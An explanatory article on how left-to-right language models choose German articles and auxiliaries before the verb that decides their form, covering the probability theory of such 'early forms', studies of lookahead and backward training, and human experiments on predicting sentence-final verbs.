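# How language models handle grammar that must be settled before the deciding word arrives

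## Which words must be chosen before the word that decides their form?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, from left to right. At each step it computes the probability of each possible next piece, given the text so far, and adds one. It cannot change a piece after adding it.

In some constructions, a word's form depends on a word that comes later, and German has many of these. In *dass sie dem Mann hilft* ("that she helps the man"), "the man" is *dem Mann* because the verb *helfen* ("to help") takes a dative object. In *dass sie den Mann sieht* ("that she sees the man"), it is *den Mann*, in the accusative. The verb comes last in both clauses, so the writer has to choose between *dem* and *den* before writing the verb that decides it. A person usually has the verb in mind by then. It is less clear whether a language model has anything comparable,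 so these sentences are useful for examining the common claim that language models merely predict the next word.

### How a language model writes

Engineers call the pieces *tokens*. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257, and some current models have more than 200,000, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026). The same word may be one token or several. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) gives the example of "tokens", which can be a single token or split into "to", "k" and "ens". Long German words are mostly split. The examples below treat every word as one token, which affects only the number of steps.

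The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every position in the text. It first mixes in information from the positions to the left, an operation called attention, and then transforms the result with a small neural network. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a *hidden state*. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, so a sentence of ten tokens produces 320 hidden states. Information moves only from left to right, so the hidden states at *dem* depend only on *dem* and what comes before it.

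From the final hidden state at the last position the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(w \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{u_v}}$$

Here $u_w$ is the score of token $w$, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

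The software then picks one token. It can always take the most probable one, but Jurafsky and Martin warn that this produces generic, repetitive text. More often it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "your" comes up about one time in seven. The chosen token joins the context, and the model repeats the computation for the next position. A model that conditions each token only on the tokens before it is *autoregressive*. It can write a draft and then a second version, but the draft stays unchanged in the context, and the model also writes the second version from left to right.

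The probability of a whole text of $t$ tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Researchers often work with a token's *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of its probability in context, $-\log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$. With logarithms to base 2, "all" at 0.44 has a surprisal of 1.2 bits, "that" at 0.08 has 3.6 bits, and a token that was certain to come has zero. Logarithms turn products into sums, so *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) computes the surprisal of a word that spans several tokens by adding up the surprisals of its tokens. The measure came into use through research on reading. As *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) recounts, the linguist John Hale proposed a link between the probabilities a parser assigns and reading time, with more unexpected words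 taking longer to read. Basic training of a language model reduces the average surprisal of the token that actually came next.

### The German clause

A German main clause has its finite verb, which carries tense and agrees with the subject, in second position, after one constituent of any length. If that constituent is not the subject, the subject comes after the verb. *Does syntax guide semantic predictions in L1 and L2 processing?*, an eye-tracking study of people listening to German, has the example *Im Sommer springt der Frosch ins Wasser*, word for word "in-the summer jumps the frog into-the water". English keeps the subject before the verb, as in "In summer, the frog jumps into the water." In a German subordinate clause with a conjunction such as *dass* ("that"), the finite verb comes at the end.

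Many German verb forms have two parts, which behave differently in the two kinds of clause. The verbs are in bold in the following examples from De Cesare's *Word order variability and change in German infinitival complements*.

| Clause | German | Word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Main, simple verb | Anja **schreibt** einen Roman | Anja writes a novel |
| Main, perfect tense | Anja **hat** einen Roman **geschrieben** | Anja has a novel written |
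| Subordinate, perfect tense | dass Anja einen Roman **geschrieben hat** | that Anja a novel written has |
| Main, separable verb | Anja **liest** eine Geschichte **vor** | Anja reads a story out |
| Subordinate, separable verb | dass Anja eine Geschichte **vorliest** | that Anja a story out-reads |

In main clauses with a two-part verb, the finite part comes second and the other part comes at the end, with the rest of the clause between them. This arrangement is called the *verb bracket*. In subordinate clauses, both parts come together at the end.

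German nouns also have gender and case. Gender is a fixed property of the noun and often arbitrary: a spoon is masculine (*der Löffel*), a fork feminine (*die Gabel*), a knife neuter (*das Messer*). Case marks the noun's role. The subject is nominative and most direct objects are accusative; recipients and the objects of certain verbs are dative; the genitive mostly expresses possession. The noun itself hardly changes, and it is the article that shows both properties. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, set out the definite articles of the singular:

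| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

German has six definite article forms for the twelve combinations of gender and case in the singular, so some forms narrow down the combination more than others. Singular *den* can only be masculine accusative, but singular *der* can be masculine nominative, feminine dative or feminine genitive.

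### Memory and lookahead

These rules create two kinds of dependency, and a left-to-right writer needs something different for each.

In an *open requirement*, an earlier word makes a later one necessary. The word *dass* requires a final verb, and *hat* as an auxiliary in second position requires a participle. By the time a model reaches the place for the final verb or the participle, the word that created the requirement is already in its context. To meet the requirement, the model has to carry the information from that word forward, perhaps across twenty others.

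An *early form* is a word whose form depends on a later word. In *dass sie dem Mann hilft* ("that she helps the man"), the article *dem* takes its case from the verb *hilft*, which the model has not yet written when it chooses the article. To get the article right other than by luck, the model must do more than retain the earlier words. It needs *lookahead*, which means using information about likely later words to choose the present one.

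Once an early form is written, it limits which deciding word can follow. After *dass sie dem Mann*, the clause can end with *hilft* but not with *sieht*. An early form is therefore rarely wrong when it is written. The fragment *dass sie den Mann* is grammatical, and the error appears only when *hilft* is added. In a model that has learned the rule, surprisal jumps at *hilft*.

### The early forms one by one

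**Case before the verb.** The two opening examples differ in one letter:

| German | Word for word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| dass sie dem Mann hilft | that she the (dative) man helps | that she helps the man |
| dass sie den Mann sieht | that she the (accusative) man sees | that she sees the man |

A writer who knows only roughly what a clause will say may not yet know which case the article needs. *Helfen* takes the dative, but *unterstützen* ("to support"), which can describe the same act, takes the accusative: *dass sie den Mann unterstützt*. De Cesare gives a similar pair, *bitten* ("to ask"), which takes an accusative object, and *befehlen* ("to command"), which takes a dative one. Choosing the dative still leaves many verbs open, since the clause could be *dass sie dem Mann ein Buch gibt* ("that she gives the man a book"). Where German marks no case, the writer has no early decision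 to make, so *dass sie Anna hilft* and *dass sie Anna sieht* are identical up to the verb.

**The auxiliary before the participle.** German forms its perfect tense with *haben* ("have") or *sein* ("be"), depending on the main verb. Okuda, Hosaka and Sasahara (2021), in *Detecting directional forces in the evolution of grammar*, cite *Kurt hat den ganzen Tag gearbeitet* ("Kurt has the whole day worked") and *Der Zug ist spät angekommen* ("the train is late arrived"). English once had the same split, as in Shakespeare's "now is he become a man". Modern English uses only "have", so writers don't have to choose.

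The choice between *haben* and *sein* in German depends largely on meaning. Keller and Sorace (2003), in *Gradient Auxiliary Selection and Impersonal Passivization in German*, place intransitive verbs on a scale. Verbs for changes of location, such as escaping, take *sein* most consistently, and verbs for deliberate activities without movement take *haben* most consistently. Speakers agree about the verbs at the two ends and vary over those in the middle, partly by region. Some verbs can take either auxiliary. *Tanzen* ("dance") takes *haben* when it describes only the activity, but *Sie sind durch den Saal getanzt* ("they are through the room danced") has *sein* because the dancers travel. The auxiliary here depends on both the phrase "through the room" and the participle, but the writer must choose *sind* before writing either.

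All this holds for main clauses. In *dass sie nach Berlin gefahren ist* ("that she to Berlin driven is") the participle precedes the auxiliary, and the choice between *ist* and *hat* becomes a matter of memory. Word order thus moves the burden from one form to another, as four versions of the same statement make plain:

| Sentence | Case of "the man" | Auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| Sie hilft dem Mann | memory | none |
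| Sie hat dem Mann geholfen | lookahead | lookahead |
| dass sie dem Mann hilft | lookahead | none |
| dass sie dem Mann geholfen hat | lookahead | memory |

Only the simplest main clauses need no lookahead for either form, and even they need it when the object comes first. In *Dem Mann hilft sie*, the dative *dem* comes before *hilft*, the verb that requires it.

**The article before its noun.** Gender works over a shorter distance, since the noun usually follows its article directly or after an adjective or two. In *mit dem Löffel* ("with the spoon") and *mit der Gabel* ("with the fork"), a model can determine the article's case from the preposition *mit*, which comes first and takes the dative, but the gender depends on the noun that follows. Because the words on the left do not suffice, Drechsel and colleagues, who studied how models choose German articles, gave their left-to-right models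 an extra component that reads the text on both sides of the gap. The earlier words can still be a strong hint, however. After *Sie isst die Suppe mit* ("she eats the soup with"), the noun is probably *Löffel*, so the article is probably *dem*.

A German article's gender and case can also both depend on later words. In *dass sie dem Mann hilft* ("that she helps the man"), *dem* is masculine because of *Mann* and dative because of *hilft*.

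**English "a" and "an".** English has few words whose form depends on a later word, and the best known is the indefinite article. It depends on the first sound of the next word, as in "an accountant" but "a good accountant". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tests models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the probable noun is "accountant", so the article should be "an". It also tests the Spanish articles *el* and *la*, which depend on the noun's gender, and the English verb in "Now there is 1", which depends on the number after it.

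**Chinese measure words.** Between a numeral and a noun, Chinese requires a word that classifies the noun, a little like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Horses take 匹, birds 只 and trees 棵, so "four horses" is 四匹马, literally "four [measure word] horse". Chinese has far more measure words than German has articles. *From BERT to LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) draws on a collection of sentences that contains 172 of them. The choice is also less strict, because several measure words may suit one noun. For a person, 个 is the general choice, while 位 is polite and goes with respected professions. An autoregressive model has to write the measure word before the noun is in its context.

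**Separable verbs** are a mixed case. *Sie nimmt das Angebot an* ("she takes the offer on") means that she accepts the offer, and *Sie nimmt den Hund mit* ("she takes the dog with") means that she takes the dog along. *Nimmt* looks the same in both, so it is not strictly an early form. Still, a writer who wants *annehmen* ("accept") must start with *nimmt* and remember to add *an* at the end. *Nimmt* does not itself require a particle, though, since *Sie nimmt den Bus* ("she takes the bus") is complete without one.

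Some particles do determine the form of an earlier word. *Sie sieht den Mann* means "she sees the man". *Sie sieht dem Mann zu* means "she watches the man", and its object is dative because the verb is *zusehen*. The article's case depends on the final *zu*, even though the finite verb *sieht* comes before the article.

### A sentence by Hölderlin

Gloeckle and colleagues illustrate the problem with a line that Friedrich Hölderlin published in 1793, in a fragment of his novel *Hyperion*:

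| Wie | konnten | auch | Worte | meiner | durstenden | Seele | genügen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| how | could | even | words | my | thirsting | soul | suffice |

The sense is roughly "How could words be enough for my thirsty soul?" The modal verb *konnten* stands near the front and opens a verb bracket, which the infinitive *genügen* closes. *Genügen* takes a dative object, and the object is *Seele*, a feminine noun. The possessive *mein* therefore needs its feminine dative form, *meiner*. After *meiner*, the participle *durstend* takes the ending *-en*. Gloeckle and colleagues argue that the sentence is easier to construct in another order:

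*Wie konnten auch Worte* → *genügen* → *Seele* → *meiner* → *durstenden*

In this order, every form on the list follows the word that determines it. In the written order, *meiner* comes two words before the noun that determines its gender and three before the verb that determines its case. If the verb were *erquicken* ("to refresh"), which takes the accusative, the line would read *meine durstende Seele erquicken*. With the neuter noun *Herz* ("heart") in place of *Seele*, it would read *meinem durstenden Herzen genügen*.

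The participle *durstenden*, by contrast, must end in *-en* after *meiner*, whichever noun or verb follows, so choosing the ending only requires remembering *meiner*. The opening words, which the proposed order leaves unchanged, also contain a form that must be chosen before the word that decides it. The verb *konnten* is plural to agree with its subject, *Worte*, which comes two words later.

The rules of probability allow either order. Write $c$ for the opening *Wie konnten auch Worte*, and leave out the two words in the middle for simplicity:

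$$P(\textit{meiner} \mid c)\,P(\textit{genügen} \mid c, \textit{meiner}) = P(\textit{genügen} \mid c)\,P(\textit{meiner} \mid c, \textit{genügen})$$

Both sides equal the probability of the two words together, so the total surprisal is also the same. But the factors differ in how hard they are to work out. Someone who already has *genügen* and *Seele* can look up the form of *meiner* in a grammar table, while an autoregressive model has to produce a probability for *meiner* before either word is in its context.

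Gloeckle and colleagues conclude that both people and language models have to follow the easier order internally (in a model's hidden states) while producing the words in the written order. They offer this as an intuition, in an appendix that supports their case for training models to predict several tokens at once, and did not test it. The grammar alone does not establish it. The case of *meiner* depends on the final verb, but a model could find a dative probable before settling on *genügen*, then choose a verb that takes one.

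## Can next-word prediction get early forms right without choosing the later word?

In principle it can. A model could write *dem* and *den* exactly as often as German writers do, and always follow them with a verb that fits, without choosing the verb beforehand. This follows from the rules of probability.

Take a clause that begins *dass sie*. Write $c$ for those words and everything before them, $a$ for the article that comes next, and $v$ for the verb at the end. By the chain rule, the probability of article and verb together is $P(v \mid c)\,P(a \mid v, c)$, the probability that the clause will end in $v$ times the probability of the article given that it does. Adding this up over all verbs leaves the probability of the article alone:

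$$P(a \mid c) = \sum_{v} P(v \mid c)\,P(a \mid v, c)$$

The correct probability of an early form is therefore an average over the words that may come later, each weighted by its own probability.

### An example with four verbs

Suppose the clause has the form *dass sie … Mann …* and only four verbs can end it.

| Final verb | Meaning | Probability | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| hilft | helps | 0.3 | dem |
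| dankt | thanks | 0.1 | dem |
| sieht | sees | 0.4 | den |
| kennt | knows | 0.2 | den |

Each verb requires one article, so $P(a \mid v, c)$ is either 1 or 0. The probability of *dem* is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and that of *den* is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. After *dem*, only *hilft* and *dankt* are possible, with probabilities 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. After *den*, *sieht* has probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 and *kennt* has probability 0.2/0.6 = 1/3.

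A writer can choose the verb and the article in either order. A verb-first writer draws a verb from the table and then adds the article it requires. An article-first writer draws *dem* with probability 0.4 or *den* with probability 0.6, then draws a verb from those that fit.

| Clause | Verb first | Article first |
|---|---|---|
| dass sie dem Mann hilft | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 |
| dass sie dem Mann dankt | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 |
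| dass sie den Mann sieht | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 |
| dass sie den Mann kennt | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 |

Neither writer makes mistakes, and a reader could not tell them apart even with a million clauses from each. So grammatical output, even with perfect statistics, cannot show that a model chose its verb in advance, and evidence for that has to come from inside the model.

The article-first writer still needs some information about what comes later. A writer who chose the article by coin toss and then picked a fitting verb would also produce only grammatical clauses, but *hilft* would appear 37.5% of the time and *sieht* only 33.3%, which reverses their true order. The right probability for the article also depends on context. If the preceding sentence describes a man who has fallen in the street, the probability of *hilft* might rise from 0.3 to 0.8. If the probabilities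 of the other verbs shrink in proportion, that of *dem* should then rise from 0.4 to about 0.83. A model that makes this adjustment is using lookahead, because *dem* has become more likely only because the likely verbs have changed, but the information it uses can be as coarse as "a dative is probably coming".

A model can get the right answer without doing the addition. German writers who mean to say *hilft* or *dankt* write *dem*, so *dem* follows such a beginning 40% of the time, and a model trained to predict the next word can learn that frequency directly. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes autoregressive models in general this way. Writing from left to right would require summing over all later tokens at every step, and the model uses a learned estimate instead of each sum. The estimate could be little more than a count for a beginning that occurs often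 in training, but the model has to generalize from other beginnings if that one never occurred.

### Does writing in another order help?

The two writers agree for the same reason that Hölderlin's line has the same total surprisal in either order. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved that any text has the same total surprisal in every order, provided that the probabilities are the true ones. They then trained 27 GPT-2-style models on neuroscience papers, some forward, some backward and some in a fixed scrambled order. The forward and backward models predicted almost equally well, though the forward models were consistently slightly better. The models trained on scrambled text predicted much worse, although in theory the order should have made no difference.

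German offers a test because a model that reads backward meets the final verb before the article. In *dass sie dem Mann hilft* ("that she helps the man"), it only has to remember *hilft* to choose the dative *dem*. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, trained forward and backward models on eight languages, including German. The backward German models did slightly worse than the forward ones, with average surprisal 1.46% higher at one size and 1.59% higher at a larger one. Luo and colleagues object that this study retrained its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) on reversed text, but Papadopoulos and colleagues report doing so only in a side check on Greek and French.

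German is no easier to predict backward than forward, which is weak evidence that early forms don't make prediction much harder for a left-to-right model. The evidence is weak because the averages cover every token, not just early forms, and because reading backward creates new early forms. In *dass sie nach Berlin gefahren ist* ("that she has gone to Berlin"), a backward model must choose *ist* before it reaches the participle *gefahren*.

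### What the sum costs

The sum is easy to compute with four verbs, but in real text almost anything can follow the article. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion ways to continue a text by two tokens and about $10^{47}$ ways to continue it by ten.

The softmax gives the probability of the next article directly, but not the probability that the clause will end in *hilft*, because many different words could come in between. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that ends in "love", where computing the exact probability of that ending means adding up the probabilities of all texts that have it. Researchers therefore can't read off which verb a model expects when it writes *dem*, and have to sample continuations or search the hidden states.

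Imposing a condition on a later word is just as hard. Suppose that in the example only *hilft* and *kennt* are allowed. Their probabilities were 0.3 and 0.2, so *hilft* should now have a probability of 0.6. A model that writes as usual and applies the restriction only at the verb will still write *dem* 40% of the time, so *hilft* will appear in only 40% of its clauses. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that exact corrections for such conditions are intractable in general, even for a rule as simple as a required ending, and that finding the single most probable text is also intractable. Picking the most probable token at each step can miss that text. If the probabilities were 0.4 for *hilft* and 0.3 each for *sieht* and *kennt*, this method would choose *den*, even though the most probable clause is the one with *dem* and *hilft*.

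A learned estimate avoids the sum, but a network can do only a limited amount of computation per token, and some texts need more. Papadopoulos and colleagues showed this with texts made of two prime numbers followed by their product. In theory, the total surprisal is 17.6 nats in either direction (a nat is the unit of surprisal with natural logarithms). The forward model, which had to multiply, reached 22.2 nats. The backward model reached 30.2 because it had to predict the product before either prime and then factor it to get the primes.

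Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) proved a theorem about this kind of difficulty in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*. Their texts consist of a logical formula followed by a solution, which is a list of values that makes the formula true. For example, "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)" is true when A, B and D are true and C is false. A complete text can be checked quickly by inserting the values. Writing one from left to right is harder, because after the formula the model needs the probability that the first value is "true", which is above zero only if some solution starts that way. Lin and colleagues show how to alter any formula slightly so that this one probability is enough to determine whether the original formula has a solution. Deciding whether a formula has a solution is the satisfiability problem, a standard NP-complete problem for which no fast general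 method is known.

An autoregressive model of these texts must therefore have a running time or a number of parameters that grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. This limit holds however much training data the model has, and even if its probabilities only need to be approximate. The proof assumes that NP-complete problems remain hard even for a program with a moderately large table of precomputed hints, which here stands for the trained parameters. Most theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Lin and colleagues add that the limit disappears if the model may write hidden intermediate symbols before the visible text, because it can then work out the solution first.

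### Why ordinary grammar is easier

Choosing a German article is much simpler than solving a satisfiability problem. The article depends only on which case the later verb takes, so a model needs just the total probability of each case rather than a separate probability for each of thousands of verbs.

Longer and more deeply nested sentences do not change this much. A common formal description of syntax is the probabilistic context-free grammar, a list of rules with a probability for each. One rule might be that a verb phrase consists of a dative object and a verb that takes the dative. Under such a grammar, the probability that a sentence begins with certain words is a sum over every possible ending, and there may be infinitely many. *A Fast Algorithm for Computing Prefix Probabilities* (Nowak and Cotterell, 2023) improves on a 1991 method that computes this sum exactly, in time that grows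 only with the cube of the number of words. Because different endings share parts, the algorithm computes the total probability of each type of phrase once, stores it, and reuses it wherever that type can occur. Dividing the result for *dass sie dem* by the result for *dass sie* gives the probability that *dem* comes next.

A language model has to learn the rules from text, and Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested whether it can in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented context-free grammars much more ambiguous than English, with sentences hundreds of symbols long, and trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on sentences generated from them. The models learned to continue sentences correctly most of the time. Their predicted probabilities were also close to the true ones. In versions with newer methods of encoding word position, the KL divergence between the two distributions (zero for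 a perfect match) stayed below 0.001. Models with about 100,000 parameters could learn a grammar derived from a standard collection of parsed English sentences, so that grammar was too easy to be worth studying.

Language models are thus well able to do the computation that syntax requires. Choosing between *dem* and *den* is difficult in practice because it depends on meaning. The probability of a dative depends on whether she is more likely to help the man or to see him, which a model has to infer from the context because syntactic rules don't cover it.

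### Next-word models as models of whole texts

If the correct probability of an article already takes its possible endings into account, a perfect next-word model is also a perfect model of whole sentences. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, make this precise. An energy-based model gives a single score $R$ to a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and converts the scores of all possible responses into probabilities:

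$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{R(x,y')}}$$

Such a model has no problem with early forms, because it scores *dass sie dem Mann hilft* as a whole. Its drawback is that the denominator sums over every possible response.

Blondel and colleagues divide $R$ into a contribution $r$ from each token. They show that an autoregressive model produces exactly the same distribution if the score $q$ that it passes to the softmax, for a token $y_t$ after the context $s$, is

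$$q(s, y_t) = r(s, y_t) + V(s \oplus y_t), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{j} e^{q(s, j)}$$

Here $s \oplus y_t$ is the context with the token added, and $j$ runs over all possible next tokens. The term $r$ is what the token contributes by itself, and $V$ is the future value, which combines the scores of everything that could follow. There is no $V$ term for the token that ends the text. Because each $V$ depends on the scores one step later, it has to be calculated backward from the end.

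In the four-verb example, suppose the article and noun contribute zero, each verb that fits the article contributes the logarithm of its probability, and each verb that doesn't fit scores minus infinity. Then $V$ is $\log(0.3 + 0.1) = \log 0.4$ after *dem* and $\log 0.6$ after *den*, and the softmax turns these into 0.4 and 0.6. The preference for *den* comes entirely from $V$, the value of the future, which adds up all the fitting verbs without selecting one. Blondel and colleagues present their result as an insight into these models' ability to plan ahead. It is one if planning means giving possible futures their proper weight, but it does not imply that the model has picked a future.

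The number of steps needed to calculate $V$ from $r$ grows exponentially with the length of the text. Training on text makes this calculation unnecessary. Blondel and colleagues prove that the lowest possible average surprisal is the same for both kinds of model, and that the scores of an autoregressive model that reaches it include the correct $V$.

That proof assumes that the model can represent any function from contexts to scores, as a table with an entry for every context could, and that training finds the best one. Real networks are finite and training is imperfect. Blondel and colleagues show that, even then, the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most $2T$ times the largest error in any score $q$, where $T$ is the maximum length. With a maximum of ten tokens and no error above 0.01, the divergence is at most 0.2. They also show that a transformer (the type of network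 behind current language models) can make the errors as small as desired, though it may have to be very wide and training is not guaranteed to find it. Their experiments confirm the theory on artificial languages small enough for a computer to carry out the full sum.

The theorem of Lin and colleagues is compatible with this equivalence because it takes model size into account, which Blondel and colleagues do not. A table of unlimited size can hold the right probability for every logical formula, but a network of practical size cannot. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that $q$ must both score the token and estimate what follows it from the text so far, and they leave open how much harder this is to learn than a score for whole texts. The estimate looks feasible for German articles because the grammar is so simple, but the equivalence does not guarantee it.

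### A gap between the ideal and the behavior

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, start from this equivalence and ask why models seem to plan so little ahead in practice. They attribute this to the difference between a prompt written by a person and the text a model itself would produce. This difference makes it uncertain which response is called for, so the model relies on its general expectations. As the model's own words accumulate in the context, the uncertainty shrinks and its expectations about the rest of the response become more stable.

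Yan and colleagues tested two models with seven to eight billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one experiment, each model wrote lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults, starting from 69 different first values. The researchers then predicted later guesses from earlier hidden states. Accuracy fell steeply as the distance between the two increased. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, it improved as the list grew, until the hidden states accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's later guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a plan taking hold. The lists may instead have become repetitive, since the models always wrote their most probable token, and a repetitive list is easy to predict without any plan.

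In the other experiment, each model received 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and had to continue the series. It then received only the 64 numbers it had written and had to continue those. The right answer is known, because the average of the first number it writes over 100 runs should equal the mean of the curve.

| True mean | Llama, after real samples | Llama, after its own | Qwen, after real samples | Qwen, after its own |
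|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.7 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 50.5 |
| 30 | 29.4 | 33.7 | 27.1 | 29.0 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 9.4 | 8.5 | 10.2 |
| 0 | −9.6 | −2.7 | −4.4 | −3.2 |
| −10 | −14.5 | −14.3 | −14.3 | −13.0 |
| −30 | −31.8 | −34.3 | −29.5 | −29.1 |
| −50 | −47.7 | −49.8 | −50.9 | −50.4 |

After real samples, Llama's first number was significantly off in six of the seven conditions and Qwen's in four. Later numbers moved back toward the true mean, sometimes after overshooting. So the models could produce roughly the right distribution even though their first number was often off, which is the false first step of the title.

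The evidence for the proposed cause is weaker. If the model's own text corrected the problem, the first number should be better in the second round. For Llama it was clearly better in three conditions but worse in two others (means of 30 and −30), and for Qwen none of the differences was significant. The downward shift may also have a simpler cause. A minus sign comes before its digits, so a model that writes the sign slightly too often will produce averages that are too low.

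Yan and colleagues say they have not shown the same pattern in ordinary prose, and lists of random numbers are very different from German clauses. Still, the result matters for early forms because a similar error there would not show in any single clause. If a model gave *dem* a probability of 0.5 where 0.4 was correct, it could still finish every clause with a fitting verb, but it would produce clauses with *dem* too often.

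### Letting the model look at possible futures

A model can also look ahead explicitly. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (Du, Mei and Eisner, 2023) describes a design in which an ordinary language model drafts five possible continuations, each five tokens long, before each token is chosen. Additional layers then attend to both the drafts and the real text to predict the next token. After *dass sie*, the drafts might include *dem Mann hilft* and *den Mann sieht*. The method uses this small random sample in place of the full sum over later words.

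Du and colleagues tested lookahead on small models and three tasks: the kind of logical formulas that Lin and colleagues discuss, words with missing letters, and inflected forms such as "running" from "run" in 52 languages. One layer with lookahead helped about as much as two ordinary layers. On the formulas, three ordinary layers plus one with lookahead predicted 88.9% of the values correctly, compared with 87.8% for four ordinary layers and 88.6% for five.

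They then replaced the drafts with nearly random strings. Performance on the formulas and the missing letters barely fell, so the gain there probably came mostly from the extra computation rather than the drafts' content. Performance on inflection fell sharply, which suggests that the model was using the drafts. Inflection is also the task closest to grammar, though its early forms are inside single words. For example, the second "n" in "running" is there because "-ing" follows. The method made the model 60 times slower, and later proposals such as *Thinking into the Future* (2026) are meant to instill lookahead through training instead.

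## How early can people and machines know the final verb?

A model that has to write *dem* or *den* before the final verb can use only the information about that verb that the earlier words contain. Speakers don't have this limit, because they know what they want to say. If the earlier words contained no information about the verb, even a perfect predictor could do no better than follow the overall frequency of each article. Researchers have measured this information by showing people and programs sentences with the verb missing and asking them to supply it.

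### Guessing a missing verb

In *Incremental Prediction of Sentence-final Verbs*, Grissom, Orita and Boyd-Graber (2016) tested how well people predict the final verb in Japanese, which puts the verb last even in main clauses. They removed the final verb phrase from 200 Wikipedia sentences and asked 36 fluent readers to choose between the original and three others that were about as frequent but clearly different in meaning. They collected five answers per sentence.

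People chose the correct verb 81.1% of the time when they could see everything before it, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 54.2% when the sentences broke off at random points, and was higher when people could see more of the sentence. Choosing from four options is much easier than thinking of the verb unaided, but some answers marked wrong were good Japanese. In one sentence, everyone picked "is recorded" where the original had "put".

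Japanese marks case with a short particle after the noun, such as *-o* for the accusative and *-ni* for the dative. In the sentences that broke off early, people did better when a larger share of the phrases carried such a marker, but the share made no measurable difference in the complete sentences. Grissom and colleagues conclude that case helps most when the reader has little other information.

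They also trained a classifier to choose among the 50 most common final verbs in each language. It added up learned weights for the words and pairs of neighboring words it had seen so far. For German, it could also use pairs of successive articles and pronouns. In *Es wurde ihnen von einem alten Freund geholfen* (literally "it was them by an old friend helped", or "an old friend helped them"), one such pair is *ihnen* and *einem*, both dative.

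| Method | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common verb | 3.7% | 6.05% |
| Classifier, with everything before the verb | 39.9% | 29.9% |

Accuracy rose over the course of the sentence in both languages. Near the end, adding only the case information to the single words helped almost as much as adding every pair of neighboring words, though neither helped much in German.

The classifier did not model sentence structure. In one Japanese example, it switched to the right verb, "strived", when it reached an accusative marker on "Confucianism", even though "Confucianism" was the object of "study", a different verb in the middle of the sentence. The classifier did much worse than people on the four-choice task.

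A later thesis, *Incremental Prediction of Sentence-final Verbs with Attentive Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced the weighted word lists with a neural network, and today's language models predict far better than either. The old figures are still useful as a lower bound on how much information the earlier words contain about the verb, since even this crude method could pick the right German verb out of 50 two times in five.

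However, these scores apply to a reader who has already seen the articles. A writer choosing between *dem* and *den* needs to know about the verb before writing the article, when fewer clues are available.

### What a dative reveals

A writer must choose an early form before reaching the verb, and a reader can use that form to help predict the verb. Levy and Keller (2013), in *Expectation and locality effects in German verb-final structures*, measured how well a dative predicts the final verb. Their sentences were elaborate versions of *Hans hat dem Sohn den Fußball versteckt* ("Hans has the son the football hidden"), meaning Hans hid the football from the son. They first asked German speakers to complete sentences that stopped just before the final participle. The ranges below cover versions with and without an additional phrase.

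| Completions in which the final verb … | No dative in the clause | Dative in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| can take a dative | 57–61% | 95–97% |
| is the verb in the original sentence | 7–12% | 16–17% |

The article's case depends only on what kind of verb will follow. A dative almost determines that kind, but many different verbs remain possible.

A dative also helps readers predict when the verb will come. Levy and Keller looked at main clauses in German newspaper text that had an auxiliary and an accusative object. The participle came directly after the object in 54.6% of these clauses. It did so in 75.6% of those that also had a dative before the object, although there were only 78 of them.

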